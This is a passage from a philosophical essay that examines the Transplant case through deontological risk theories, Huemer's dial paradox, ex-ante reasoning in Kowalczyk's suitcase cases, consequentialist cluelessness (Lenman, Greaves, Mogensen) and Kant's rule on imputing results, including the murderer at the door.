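An absolutist who adopted this method would lose his absolute ban, because with any finite weight on killing, saving enough lives would justify it. An infinite weight doesn't help because, as Tarsney points out, even a minute chance of an infinitely bad act has an infinitely bad expected value, so an almost perfectly safe act would look no better than a murder. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) nevertheless argue in *Axiological absolutism and risk* that orthodox expected utility theory can help absolutists answer their critics. Tarsney thinks that deontologists who use finite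 weights have given up most of what made their view distinctive.

Lazar keeps more of deontology than the arithmetic implies. He rejects the usual rule of choosing the option with the highest expected value, because he thinks people are permitted to refuse large sacrifices for slightly better results. He also thinks that when a soldier kills an innocent person, the act is worse the more likely it seemed that the victim was innocent, because taking a greater risk with someone's life shows greater disrespect. If he is right, the reason not to kill has no single fixed weight, such as 20, and the calculation is less simple. *Anton's Game* (Lazar 2016) examines other shortcomings of a simple expected-value approach when the same person faces a risky choice repeatedly.

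Tenenbaum doubts that deontologists should multiply the wrongness of an act by its probability. Even if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, a 10 per cent risk of telling a lie need not involve a tenth of the disrespect. He thinks risk changes what kind of act someone performs. A man seriously endangers children if he drives a truck through tall crops where they often play. He does not seriously endanger them if he makes the same trip during the harvest, when a strict rule keeps them away, although he still cannot guarantee their safety. We may owe it to people not to seriously endanger them without owing them a guarantee of safety.

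Tenenbaum also describes a boatman who can try to rescue three people in one bay, with a 98 per cent chance of arriving in time, or three in another, with a 97 per cent chance. He thinks the boatman may flip a coin to give both groups a fair chance, whereas simply maximising the expected number of lives saved would mean going to the first bay. His view fits ordinary moral language well and doesn't require him to defend a risk threshold such as 5 per cent. But the line between endangering people and failing to guarantee their safety is vague, and a thousand acts that each fall on the safe side of it may together be almost certain to kill someone.

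### Two wrongs that make a right

The sniper may perform either of her two acts alone, but not both. Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, describes the reverse case, without any uncertainty. Mary works in a prison where machines are torturing two innocent prisoners, A and B. She can't turn the machines off, but she can turn two dials, and she turns both. One dial increases A's pain and reduces B's by twice as much, and the other increases B's pain and reduces A's by twice as much.

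| | A's pain | B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 3 |
| After the first dial | 4 | 1 |
| After both dials | 2 | 2 |

A deontologist would normally say that Mary may not torture one innocent person more severely to relieve another. So it seems wrong to turn the first dial, and wrong to turn the second once she has turned the first. Huemer adds the principle that if one act is wrong, and a second is wrong given the first, then it is wrong to do both. But turning both dials leaves each prisoner in less pain and harms nobody else. If a single dial had the same effect as both turns, Mary would surely be right to turn it, and Huemer thinks that the permissibility of conduct cannot depend on whether we count it as one action or two. A consequentialist avoids the paradox by approving of each turn.

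Huemer considers several replies, one of which is that the prisoners might consent, each agreeing to more pain on condition that Mary also turns the other dial. But a prisoner might be so indignant at being tortured that he refuses any increase, even though he would prefer both turns to neither. It would be odd if Mary then had to leave both men in greater pain. Another reply is that she doesn't increase B's pain, since he ends up with less than at the start. Huemer answers with the example of a sadist who turns up the current on a machine that is gradually failing. The victim's pain keeps falling, but the sadist still harms him by making it fall more slowly.

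A better reply is that a harm isn't wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that benefits everyone affected. Huemer calls this ad hoc and changes the case by adding a delay. Mary turns only the first dial and then resigns. Ten years later she meets the same prisoners in the same situation at another prison, and turns only the second dial. Both acts seem wrong, and Huemer sees no reason why shortening the delay to one second should make them right.

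The important difference may be Mary's plan, though, rather than the length of the delay. If Mary turns both dials as parts of one plan, she can tell A truthfully that the plan will spare him pain. She could not have told him this ten years earlier, when she had no plan to help him. The drawback of this reply is that whether Mary may turn a dial now depends on her plans. If, as Huemer supposes, she would have turned each dial whether or not she turned the other, a deontologist would have to say that she acts wrongly even though both prisoners benefit.

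### When everyone's chances improve

Mary's plan is good for both prisoners. Even a killing can be good for everyone ex ante, that is, judged by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die. In *People in Suitcases*, Kowalczyk (2022) imagines that A, B and C are each inside a suitcase. A trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Somebody has shuffled them, so nobody knows who is where. A bystander can push a lever that topples the suitcase on the footbridge into the trolley's path, killing the person inside and saving the other two. Pushing the lever lowers each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3.

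The six people in Transplant could only imagine not knowing which of them was healthy, but the people in the suitcases really don't know where they are. Kowalczyk compares three views of what the bystander should do.

| View | Nobody knows who is where | Everyone knows who is where |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism (no constraints) | push | push |
| Ex-ante deontology | push | do not push |
| Ex-post deontology | do not push | do not push |

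Ex-ante deontologists can say that Nozick's complaint about uncompensated sacrifice does not apply here, since each of the three gets a better chance of living. Kieran Setiya is more cautious. He holds that the bystander may push but need not, because a person's interest in surviving is hard to weigh against his autonomy. Kowalczyk replies that the case would seem no different if the people were children too young to have autonomy.

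One might object that not everybody gains. Whoever is on the footbridge will certainly live if the bystander does nothing and certainly die if he pushes, so pushing lowers the risk only for people we identify as A, B and C. Anna Mahtani has raised a similar puzzle about ex ante reasoning in general. Kowalczyk is not very troubled by it, because a version of the argument can use objective chances instead of people's knowledge. If a genuinely random process shuffled the suitcases after the bystander had committed himself to pushing, there would be no fact at the time of his commitment about who would be on the footbridge.

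Caspar Hare asks how much the bystander has to know before pushing becomes wrong. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) quotes his image of a red, fleshy ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase. It seems absurd that seeing an ear should settle whether pushing is wrong. But an ex-ante deontologist can answer that new information matters only if it changes somebody's chances. If the ear could belong to any of the three, pushing still gives each a 1/3 risk of death.

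### Kamm's ambulance and Frick's test

A case of Frances Kamm's suggests that killing someone can be wrong even under a policy that benefits everyone ex ante. A town could save more lives if its ambulance drivers did not stop for a pedestrian when stopping would mean that several patients on board die. Suppose the town has 10,000 people, the policy would save five patients and kill one pedestrian a year, and every resident has the same chance of being one of those patients and the same chance of being that pedestrian. Each resident's yearly risk of death would fall by 4 in 10,000. Kamm still thinks it would be wrong for the driver to run the pedestrian over.

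This policy differs from just having an ambulance. A town that buys an ambulance can expect even careful drivers to kill someone occasionally, but they will brake whenever they can. Under this policy, a driver sees a person in the road and drives on. We could not expect the pedestrian to accept that last year's statistics justify his death, any more than we could expect the young man in Transplant to accept it.

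Johann Frick defends an ex ante view that can explain the difference. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), he argues that we can justify imposing a risk by showing each person that it was a reasonable gamble for him, given what anyone could know at the time. When a policy has several stages, Frick's "decomposition test" requires that each stage also be justifiable in this way when the agent reaches it. The ambulance policy fails because the driver must eventually kill a pedestrian who has nothing left to gain. A hospital's policy of killing one healthy person whenever this would save five would fail for the same reason, even if everyone had favoured it before anyone fell ill. Toppling the suitcase in a single push passes because the bystander never reaches a stage at which he knows which person will lose.

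Kowalczyk argues that such views go wrong when the bystander will learn more later. Suppose the lever is stiff, so the bystander has to push from 12:00 until 13:15, but at 13:00 he will see who is where. An ex-ante deontologist starts pushing because doing so improves everyone's prospects, then stops at 13:00 because it no longer improves those of the person on the footbridge. He ends up saving nobody and terrifying the person on the footbridge.

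Someone who follows Frick's test could foresee this and never start. Kowalczyk notes that the test resembles this kind of foresight, but changes the case again. The lever now moves easily, and the bystander can push it at 12:00 or wait until 13:00, when he will know who is on the footbridge. If he pushes early, the two survivors must listen to an hour of screaming. He knows that at 13:00 he would refuse to push, so he pushes at 12:00. By avoiding finding out whom he was killing, he has left the survivors worse off than if he had waited and then pushed.

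In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Thomson avoided this result by allowing the bystander to push at 13:00. She allowed killing a member of a group if it was once to every member's advantage that one of them would later die, and the only change since is that we know who. Kowalczyk objects that whether a killing is permissible would then depend on the distant past. In Transplant, we would have to find out whether the young man and the five patients had ever been equally likely to need organs. If they had, the surgeon might be allowed to operate, and we would be wrong to be confident that he may not. Frick's test protects the young man better, but it sometimes encourages people to act before they learn who would die.

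An ex-post deontologist avoids all this by refusing to push even when nobody knows who is where. To challenge this, Kowalczyk adapts a case of Hare's in which three buttons split the push into three choices. A second trolley is heading for a second track, which has its own footbridge and three suitcases of sand. Button *a* moves A to the matching place beside the second track, and the suitcase on the second footbridge then falls and stops the second trolley. This saves A if he was on the original track, but if he was on the footbridge, he falls and dies. His risk of death drops from 2/3 to 1/3, and nobody else's changes. Buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C.

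It seems right to press *a* rather than nothing, *a* and *b* rather than only *a*, and all three rather than two. But pressing all three has the same result as toppling the suitcase in the original case, which an ex-post deontologist thinks is worse than doing nothing. His preferences therefore go in a circle. Kowalczyk describes a timer that exploits this circle. Someone with these preferences stops it immediately, which frightens the survivor. If he had done nothing, two people would still have died, but the survivor would have been spared the fright.

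A deontologist could break the circle by denying that the presses are independent. If only A moves, he can't be a means of saving anyone, because the other suitcases on that track contain sand. Once B and C have joined him, his death might save them. But pressing *c* for C's sake does not make A any more likely to die. A bystander who refused would leave C with a 2/3 risk of death when he could reduce it to 1/3 without making anyone worse off, and most people would expect a surgeon to reduce the risk in the same way for an unconscious patient.

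## Can a consequentialist judge the killing without knowing its long-run effects?

Someone who topples a suitcase onto a track can work out each person's chance of dying, but the surgeon has no such figures for most effects of his choice. If the five patients recover, they will take jobs, have children and cause car accidents, and so would the young man if he went home. A consequentialist who counts every effect, however remote, has to explain how the surgeon can judge the operation when he can foresee so few of them.

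### Why the choice changes who is born

An identity-affecting act changes which people will come to exist. Killings and rescues are examples. If the surgeon operates, the young man will never have the children he might have had, and the patients may have children who would otherwise never have existed.

Much smaller acts can do the same. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes where both of them are from then on, so they delay other people, who delay others in turn. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of even a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, and a different child is born. The surgeon can't avoid such effects by refusing to operate, because the young man's drive home and the five families' funeral arrangements will also delay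 people.

The effects multiply over time. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, says that changing a few people in one generation changes, on average, at least twice as many in the next. At that rate, one changed child leads to 1,024 changed people ten generations later. The real number grows faster, because this count leaves out strangers who meet earlier or later because of the changed people. *The Cluelessness Objection* compares the process to a snowball, because each new person alters when other couples conceive.

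Some of the people who exist because of an act will matter a great deal. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story about Johann Kühberger, a musician at Passau cathedral, who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Nobody watching from the bank could have known of any reason not to save him.

### Do the effects fade?

G. E. Moore saw the difficulty in 1903. He tentatively suggested that as time passes, events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever act we choose. An act's remote effects would then be only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". J. J. C. Smart was more confident, writing that very remote consequences approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". If Smart was right, the surgeon can ignore effects beyond some point in the future.

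Greaves thinks that identity-affecting acts, which change who comes to exist, refute this view. The difference between everything one child does and everything another would have done is not trivial, and the number of such differences grows with each generation. Shiller suggests that Moore, writing when little was known about genetics, may not have grasped how far the effects of a change in who exists can spread.

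Shiller nevertheless defends a version of the fading view, assuming that some events are genuinely random. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a deck and shuffle fairly, you are no more likely to draw it than any other card. The generations between an act and the distant future may shuffle history in a similar way. Many futures are possible if the surgeon operates, and many others if he refuses. Large random samples from the same population tend to resemble each other, so wars and famines might occur in about the same proportion of futures in both groups. The operation could then determine who the next tyrant is without changing the probability that there will be one.

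This argument works only if chance events are very common, and Shiller admits that it is unclear whether there are any at all. It also works only for effects that resemble shuffling a deck of cards. If operating makes the population larger, or makes surgeons more willing to kill, the effect is more like adding cards to the deck.

Chance also creates a problem for judging acts by their actual results. If the surgeon refuses, there may be no fact about which of many possible futures would have followed from operating. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, raises this doubt about the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If he is right, even someone who knew all the facts could not always say which choice had the better outcome.

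### Lenman's argument

James Lenman used these facts against consequentialism in a 2000 paper. He imagined a bandit called Richard who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. Richard kills everyone except a pregnant woman named Angie, whom he spares on a whim. If Angie was an ancestor of Hitler, sparing her was a necessary condition of the Holocaust.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, set out his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows.

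1. Identity-affecting acts, and acts that lead to them, normally have massive effects that we can't trace.
2. Many of the most important acts are identity-affecting, and many apparently trivial acts lead to ones that are.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of such acts are "a drop in the ocean" of their actual consequences.
4. Consequentialism says that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
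5. So if consequentialism is true, we have almost no way to tell whether such acts are right.
6. Hitler's decision to begin the Holocaust was a dramatically identity-affecting act.
7. So if consequentialism is true, we have almost no way to tell whether he acted wrongly.
8. But we can tell that he acted wrongly.
9. So consequentialism is false.

If Lenman's argument works, utilitarianism gives the surgeon in Transplant no usable verdict, and both sides of the debate have assumed too much. Utilitarians who tell the surgeon to operate and critics who call that verdict monstrous both think the theory supports operating.

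Shiller's shuffled deck casts doubt on the first premise. Consequentialists more often reject the fourth, saying that an act's rightness depends on its expected consequences. Greaves calls an act *objectively* better than another if its actual consequences would be better, and *subjectively* better if its expected value is higher. She also points out that the problem isn't unique to consequentialists, since any plausible theory gives consequences some weight, and deontologists who forbid causing harm face a related difficulty with the distant deaths their acts may cause.

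### A million later effects

Greaves argues that a consequentialist also can't count on the large, unforeseeable effects cancelling out. She compares them to a random walk, a series of steps that are each equally likely to go forwards or backwards. After many steps, the walker will have retraced most of them but is unlikely to be back at the starting point.

Suppose that choosing to operate will have a million later effects, each independent of the others and equally likely to save one life or end one. For *n* such effects, the net number of lives saved or lost differs from zero by about √(2*n*/π) on average, which is about 798 lives for a million effects. This is far below the possible maximum of a million, because most of the gains and losses cancel, but it is still about 200 times the foreseeable gain of four lives.

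Operating turns out better unless the later effects cause a net loss of four or more lives. The chance that it turns out better is about 50.12 per cent, with a 0.08 per cent chance of an exact tie and a 49.80 per cent chance that it turns out worse.

| Later effects | Typical net effect, in lives | Chance that operating turns out better | Expected gain, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 62% | 4 |
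| 10,000 | 80 | 51.2% | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 798 | 50.12% | 4 |
| 100,000,000 | 7,979 | 50.01% | 4 |

With a million later effects, the surgeon would need a foreseeable gain of about 1,645 lives to be 95 per cent sure that operating was for the best. Real effects would vary in size, and many would be connected, as when one dictator causes thousands of deaths. Such connections usually make the total more variable, so the true chance that operating was for the best could be even closer to 50 per cent.

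Each later effect is as likely to save a life as to lose one, so it adds nothing to the expected gain, which stays at four. A utilitarian who goes by expected value can therefore admit that he has almost no idea whether operating will turn out better and still conclude that the surgeon should operate.

Lenman thought this gave consequentialists only a very weak reason, since four lives are so few compared with everything else at stake. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes answer that a human life is no less valuable because other lives are at stake. Four lives are a small fraction of 798, but they matter as much as they did before we considered the later effects.

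Lenman also asked why a consequentialist should go by expected value. If the reason is that doing so produces the best actual results, the consequentialist needs knowledge of long-run effects that nobody has. According to the notes, expected value may instead be a better standard of rightness in its own right, because it better reflects what morality is about. This seems a natural view for someone who thinks moral theories should guide people with limited information, but it implies that the right act may quite often be the one with the worse consequences.

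### The principle of indifference

The calculation assumes that each later effect is as likely to be good as bad. To defend this assumption, a consequentialist needs some form of the principle of indifference. According to this principle, if your evidence gives you no more reason to believe one of several exclusive possibilities than another, you should consider them equally probable. For example, if you know only that someone is about to toss a coin, you should give heads a probability of one half.

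Lenman rejected the principle, and many philosophers agree with him, because it doesn't specify how to list the possibilities, and different lists can give contradictory probabilities. Suppose you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, and that each cover has a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", the principle seems to give red a probability of one half. If they are red, blue, yellow and so on, it gives red a much lower probability.

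Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be true, even if nobody has yet formulated it. People who draw conclusions from medical trials, for example, typically start from a "flat" set of probabilities that favours no hypothesis. Someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Greaves also thinks the case of the old lady is clear, because for any story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does.

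Some of the effects in Transplant have this symmetry. A nurse who stays late for the operation may meet her future husband on the last bus, but she might equally have met him on the earlier one. The symmetry is less exact for descendants. The heart patient's great-granddaughter might start a war, but so might the young man's. However, there are five patients and only one young man, so if all six are equally likely to have children, the other four patients' descendants have no counterparts.

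Even a tiny departure from symmetry could matter. If each of the million effects had a 50.0002 per cent chance of costing a life, instead of exactly 50 per cent, the expected loss from the later effects would be four lives, enough to offset the whole foreseeable gain. Nobody could measure probabilities that precisely, so the surgeon can rely on the cancellation only if he has a reason to think the possibilities match exactly.

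### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases like the old lady's, where the unforeseeable effects have exact counterparts and so cancel out in the expected value. She contrasts this with "complex cluelessness", which arises when a choice between two acts meets three conditions.

1. We have some reasons to think that the first act's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than the second's.
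2. We have some reasons to think that the second act's would tend to be substantially better than the first's.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against one another.

Her main example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. Saving a child adds a person to the population and may also change how many children other parents have. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These effects could be much larger than the benefit to the child, and the arguments on the two sides are too different to cancel by symmetry.

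In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) argues that Greaves's account of simple cluelessness is too strict. Someone who helps the old lady becomes more likely to befriend her or fall in love with her son, so the probabilities of later events aren't exactly the same whether or not they help. Friederich proposes that cluelessness is simple if we have no reason to expect either act's unforeseeable consequences to be substantially better. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* goes further and argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that consequentialists therefore have a worse problem than Greaves believes.

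If the distinction does hold, Transplant involves both kinds. Delays in traffic and chance meetings produce simple cluelessness. But if the surgeon operates, four more people will be alive to have children, so the surgeon also has to consider the effects of a larger population. Mogensen cites evidence that larger populations have produced more technical innovation, and arguments that additional lives worth living are good in themselves, but also evidence that population growth strains the natural world. If all five patients were past having children and the young man was not, operating would probably mean fewer descendants instead.

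The chance of exposure is another source of complexity. The surgeon can foresee that people who hear about the killing may stop trusting doctors, but it is harder to predict what would happen if the story came out thirty years later. The scandal might discourage people from donating organs for a generation, or it might lead a government to set up a better donation scheme that saves thousands. Neither possibility is exactly matched by one in which sending a healthy man home from his check-up has the same effect.

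### When the expected value has no definite sign

Complex cluelessness can make it impossible to say whether the expected gain is positive or negative. Suppose the effects of the additional population will either save a hundred more lives or cause a hundred deaths. Let *p* be the probability that they will save lives. The expected gain from operating is then 4 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is more than 48 per cent.

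| | First assignment | Second assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the effects save 100 lives | 55% | 45% |
| Probability that they cost 100 lives | 45% | 55% |
| Expected later effect | +10 | −10 |
| Foreseeable gain | +4 | +4 |
| Expected gain from operating | +14 | −6 |

Someone who accepts the first assignment thinks the surgeon should operate, and someone who accepts the second thinks he should refuse. Mogensen argues that evidence this incomplete and ambiguous may not support any single assignment, in which case a rational person's beliefs would correspond to a set of probability functions. If the set includes every value of *p* from 45 to 55 per cent, the expected gain ranges from −6 to +14.

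Mogensen finds a rule called maximality plausible for such cases, though he does not insist on any rule. Under maximality, an agent should prefer one act to another only if the first has higher expected value according to every function in the set. An act is permissible if no alternative beats it in this way. The surgeon has no preference between operating and refusing, so both are permissible.

This is different from a tie, where saving one more patient would make operating better. Here, a sixth patient would raise the foreseeable gain from four to five, but with the same later effects, the expected gain would still range from −5 to +15. Adding more patients wouldn't necessarily help, because they would also have descendants. If the later effects grow in proportion to the number of additional survivors, at 25 lives gained or lost for each, then on the second assignment every additional patient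 reduces the expected gain by 1.5 lives.

Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value on *any* function in the set. This rule would forbid the surgeon both to operate and to refuse. On a third view, it is indeterminate whether either act is permissible. She thinks this view best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable, since someone facing a tie can happily pick either option. But she also takes seriously the possibility that the discomfort is a mistake and that the surgeon should just settle on a probability. If he chose 50 per cent, the expected gain from operating would be four lives, but a colleague with the same evidence who chose 47 per cent would expect a loss of two lives and so have the opposite duty.

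Under maximality, utilitarianism no longer requires the killing but still permits it, and it may also permit killings that save nobody. Suppose a man murders his neighbour for money. The foreseeable loss is one life, and if the expected later effects range from −10 to +10 lives, the total ranges from −11 to +9. It is then also indeterminate whether the murder makes things worse in expectation, so Lenman's complaint about Hitler applies even to a consequentialist who uses expected value.

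Mogensen admits that he can't prove our probabilities must be so spread out and relies partly on intuition. A utilitarian could therefore say that the evidence about ordinary murders is good enough to give a definite answer. But the utilitarian would need a reason for excluding the unfavourable probability functions other than disliking the verdict they lead to.

### Patterns of action and sensitive causes

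Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, uses statistical theory to argue that Lenman was too pessimistic. Even if we can't predict the effects of one act, we have good reason to believe that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and to recommend strategies based on them.

In the random walk, one operation has a foreseeable gain of four lives and a typical net later effect of 798. If surgeons perform 10,000 such operations, each with its own million independent effects, the foreseeable gain rises to 40,000 lives, while the typical later effect grows only to about 80,000. The whole series then has a 66 per cent chance of doing more good than harm. After a million operations, the foreseeable gain is four million lives and the typical later effect is about 800,000, so the series is almost certain to do more good than harm.

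This reply works against simple cluelessness, where the later effects have no overall tendency. It doesn't remove complex cluelessness, because repeating an act also repeats any systematic harm it does. On the second assignment above, a million operations would have an expected loss of six million lives. It is also unclear whether the surgeon's act belongs to the pattern "save more people rather than fewer", which probably has a good record, or "kill patients when it seems to be for the best", which probably does not.

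Friederich uses the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between sensitive and insensitive causation. A causal relation is sensitive if small changes in the circumstances would have disrupted it. Pressing a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so this relation is fairly insensitive. Now suppose that someone helps an old lady across the road, which alters the traffic and leads a couple to meet and later have a son called Max. Max's existence depended on the help, but it depended just as much on countless other details, so Friederich thinks it is arbitrary to single out the help as *the* cause.

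In Transplant, removing the young man's heart causes his death under almost any circumstances. A war in 2150 that depended on the operation would also depend on countless other things, which may explain why we would blame the surgeon for the death but not for the war. A utilitarian, however, is comparing outcomes, not assigning blame. If the war would not have happened without the operation, an objective consequentialist has to count it as a difference between the two outcomes.

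The distinction is more useful to someone who judges acts by their expected value. If an effect depends on thousands of unknown details, the surgeon usually has no reason to think that operating makes it more likely than refusing does. But simple cluelessness can also occur without sensitive causation, as in one of Friederich's examples. Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork in the road without a signpost. Her choice will reliably determine whether she reaches the harbour, but she has no reason to prefer either road.

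MIT OpenCourseWare's notes consider a more drastic restriction. In ordinary speech, we often say that a coincidence or another person's free choice breaks a causal chain. If an act's consequences include only what it causes in this narrow sense, the war in 2150 would not be a consequence of the operation. But the notes warn that this restriction may depart too far from the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons to relieve a famine don't seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused it.

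### Accepting ignorance

A consequentialist could also accept that we rarely know which acts are right. Joe Slater argues in a 2026 article in *The Journal of Ethics* that consequentialists can take this position, and that such ignorance doesn't count against the truth of their theory. There might be a fact about whether the surgeon should operate even if nobody can find it out, just as there is a fact about how many people will be alive in the year 3000.

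In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compared Lenman's argument to scepticism about the external world. We can't rule out that everything we see is an illusion, but few people conclude that there is no real world. He thought cluelessness about long-run effects should be no more of a problem for consequentialists than scepticism is for people who believe in a mind-independent reality.

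The comparison is imperfect because most of us have no particular reason to believe our senses are deceiving us, whereas reproductive biology gives us good reason to believe our acts have large effects we can't trace. Accepting ignorance also means rejecting Lenman's eighth premise, that we can tell that Hitler acted wrongly. Someone who is more certain of this premise than of any moral theory will be unwilling to reject it. Slater himself doubts that many people will be satisfied, but suggests that our dissatisfaction may reveal what we demand from a moral theory.

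His second response concerns "closed scenarios", cases described so that massive causal ramification is impossible. Suppose the surgeon, the young man and the five patients are the last people alive, none of them can have children, and an asteroid will destroy the Earth in ten years. If nothing else of value is at stake, the original utilitarian argument for operating applies again.

Transplant is a closed scenario if we take literally the stipulation that nothing matters except five lives against one. Lenman's argument therefore doesn't save utilitarians from the case that embarrasses them most, because critics can exclude the unknown effects from the case and ask whether the killing would be right then. Utilitarians can still complain that such a case is fanciful, as Sprigge did about McCloskey's examples, and Slater makes his point conditional on closed scenarios being possible.

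### Setting aside the unknown effects

Many people would say that the surgeon should ignore the effects he can't assess and decide based on those he can. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop this idea into a theory in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Like Mogensen, they represent uncertain beliefs by sets of probabilities, and they describe two ways of "bracketing", or setting aside, the consequences about which an agent is clueless.

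In *bottom-up* bracketing, the agent asks which option is better for each individual, sets aside everyone for whom there is no definite answer, and adds up the gains and losses of the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, the agent finds the largest groups for which there is a definite answer about which option gives more total welfare. If the answer is the same for all of these groups, the agent follows it.

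These methods can give different results. Kollin and colleagues discuss an example with two options, where each option's outcome depends on whether some event happens. The agent has no idea how likely the event is.

| Option | Event happens: welfare of persons 1, 2 and 3 | Event doesn't happen: welfare of persons 1, 2 and 3 | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

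Person 1 is certainly better off with A. For persons 2 and 3, the better option depends on the unknown probability, so bottom-up bracketing sets them aside and chooses A. But B produces nine more units of welfare in total, whatever happens. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because it compares the total for all three people and so chooses B.

The pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends choosing A. It argues that moral reasons come from individual people, and that person 1 is the only one with a definite complaint about either option. This resembles Rawls's objection that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. A utilitarian will find the argument hard to accept, since choosing A means giving up nine units of welfare that are certain to go to somebody.

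Neither method would necessarily protect the young man. If the surgeon can set aside everyone except the six people in the hospital, operating is definitely better for five and worse for one, so bracketing would restore the original utilitarian argument for the killing.

But the surgeon probably can't set aside everyone else. Because his choice affects who is born, many future people will exist only if he operates, and many others only if he refuses. If a happy life benefits the person who has it, compared with never existing, each person in the first group has a definite interest in his operating, and each person in the second in his refusing. Bottom-up bracketing can't ignore these interests, and the surgeon can't tell which group has more at stake. Top-down bracketing has a similar problem, because the interests of one large group may favour operating while those of another favour refusing.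 Bracketing gives the surgeon clear advice only if he can discount these people's interest in existing, or has some other way to compare people who would never live in the same world.

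## Does a deontologist have to answer for distant effects?

A deontologist who forbids the operation doesn't need to know whether it would turn out for the best. But most deontologists also think we have strong reasons not to cause deaths, and either choice will lead to many deaths over the centuries. Even the young man's drive home will change who is born, and a few of the people born because of it will kill someone in a traffic accident. A deontologist has to say whether such deaths count against the surgeon.

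### Kant's rule

In *Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant held that whether we may impute an act's results to the agent depends on what he owed. To impute an act to someone is to judge that he is its free author and can deserve credit or blame for it. If he does exactly what he owes, or omits a meritorious act, one beyond what he owes, we may not impute the results to him, whether they are good or bad. If he does more than he owes, we may credit him with the good results, and if he does wrong, we may hold the bad results against him.

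Under Kant's rule, a surgeon who refuses to operate does what he strictly owes the young man, so he is not to blame for the five patients' deaths or any cyclist's. If he operates, he must answer for the young man's death, the deaths of people who later avoid hospitals, and a war that the heart patient's great-grandson starts. The five rescues don't offset any of this, because under the rule only someone who does more than he owes gets credit for good results.

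Kant's rule avoids the problem utilitarians have with unknown distant effects. The surgeon has to know his duty before he can tell which results he must answer for, so distant results can't help determine his duty. But the rule treats people very unequally. Suppose one man keeps a guest at a party for five extra minutes by telling a small lie, and another does so by telling a true story. The two delays affect traffic equally, and over two hundred years they may lead to equally many deaths. Under Kant's rule, the first man has to answer for every death his lie leads to, and the second for none.

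### The murderer at the door

Kant applied the same idea to lying. In a pamphlet of 1796, the French politician Benjamin Constant complained that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He said that a "German philosopher" had even called it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is pursuing, is hiding in our house. *On a supposed right to lie from philanthropy (1797)* (Wood, 2012) explains that a note to the German translation reported that Constant meant Kant. Kant had not published this claim, but he defended it in his reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

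Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, corrects several common beliefs about the case. The example is much older than Kant, with roots in the Hebrew Bible and Xenophon, and neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door. In the traditional story, the pursuer openly carries a weapon and threatens to kill the householder too unless he answers yes or no, which is why Kant doesn't suggest staying silent.

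Kant conceded that the liar does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thought the liar wrongs mankind in general, because he does what he can to make people stop believing each other's declarations, and contracts depend on that belief. Timmermann calls this argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis. He also points out that the essay belongs to the philosophy of law. By the 1790s, Kant's ethical objection to lying was that the liar violates a duty to himself.

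Kant imagined that the householder says his friend is not there, unaware that the friend has slipped out of the house. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thought we could justly accuse the householder of causing this death, because neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if the householder had said what he believed. But Kant held that a householder who tells the truth is blameless in law whatever happens. He may harm his friend without wronging him. Kant called such harm an accident, because a man who must speak, and must speak truthfully, is not free to choose.

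This harm hardly seems an accident, since the householder knows what the murderer wants and gives it to him. The friend is much more likely to survive if the householder lies, though a lie could lead to his death and the truth could save him. Suppose the householder puts his friend's chance of surviving at 90 per cent if he lies and 10 per cent if he tells the truth. Kant tells him to ignore this difference, but holds him responsible for the death if he lies and the lie fails.

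A deontologist can reject Kant's verdict about the lie and keep his rule about results. If we have no strict duty to be truthful to murderers, the householder does no wrong by lying, and under Kant's rule we can't blame him if the lie goes badly. The example is therefore mainly a problem for Kant's list of strict duties. But it also shows a danger in the rule, because if we are mistaken about someone's duty, we will also be mistaken about whether he must answer for the results. The surgeon's refusal is easier to defend than the householder's honesty, because the surgeon gives nobody the means to kill the five patients, who would die of their diseases even if he had never met them.

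Many contemporary deontologists can't use Kant's rule in this way. They think an act may be wrong partly because of the harm it risks, so they can't decide whether it is wrong before considering its results.

### The Paralysis Argument

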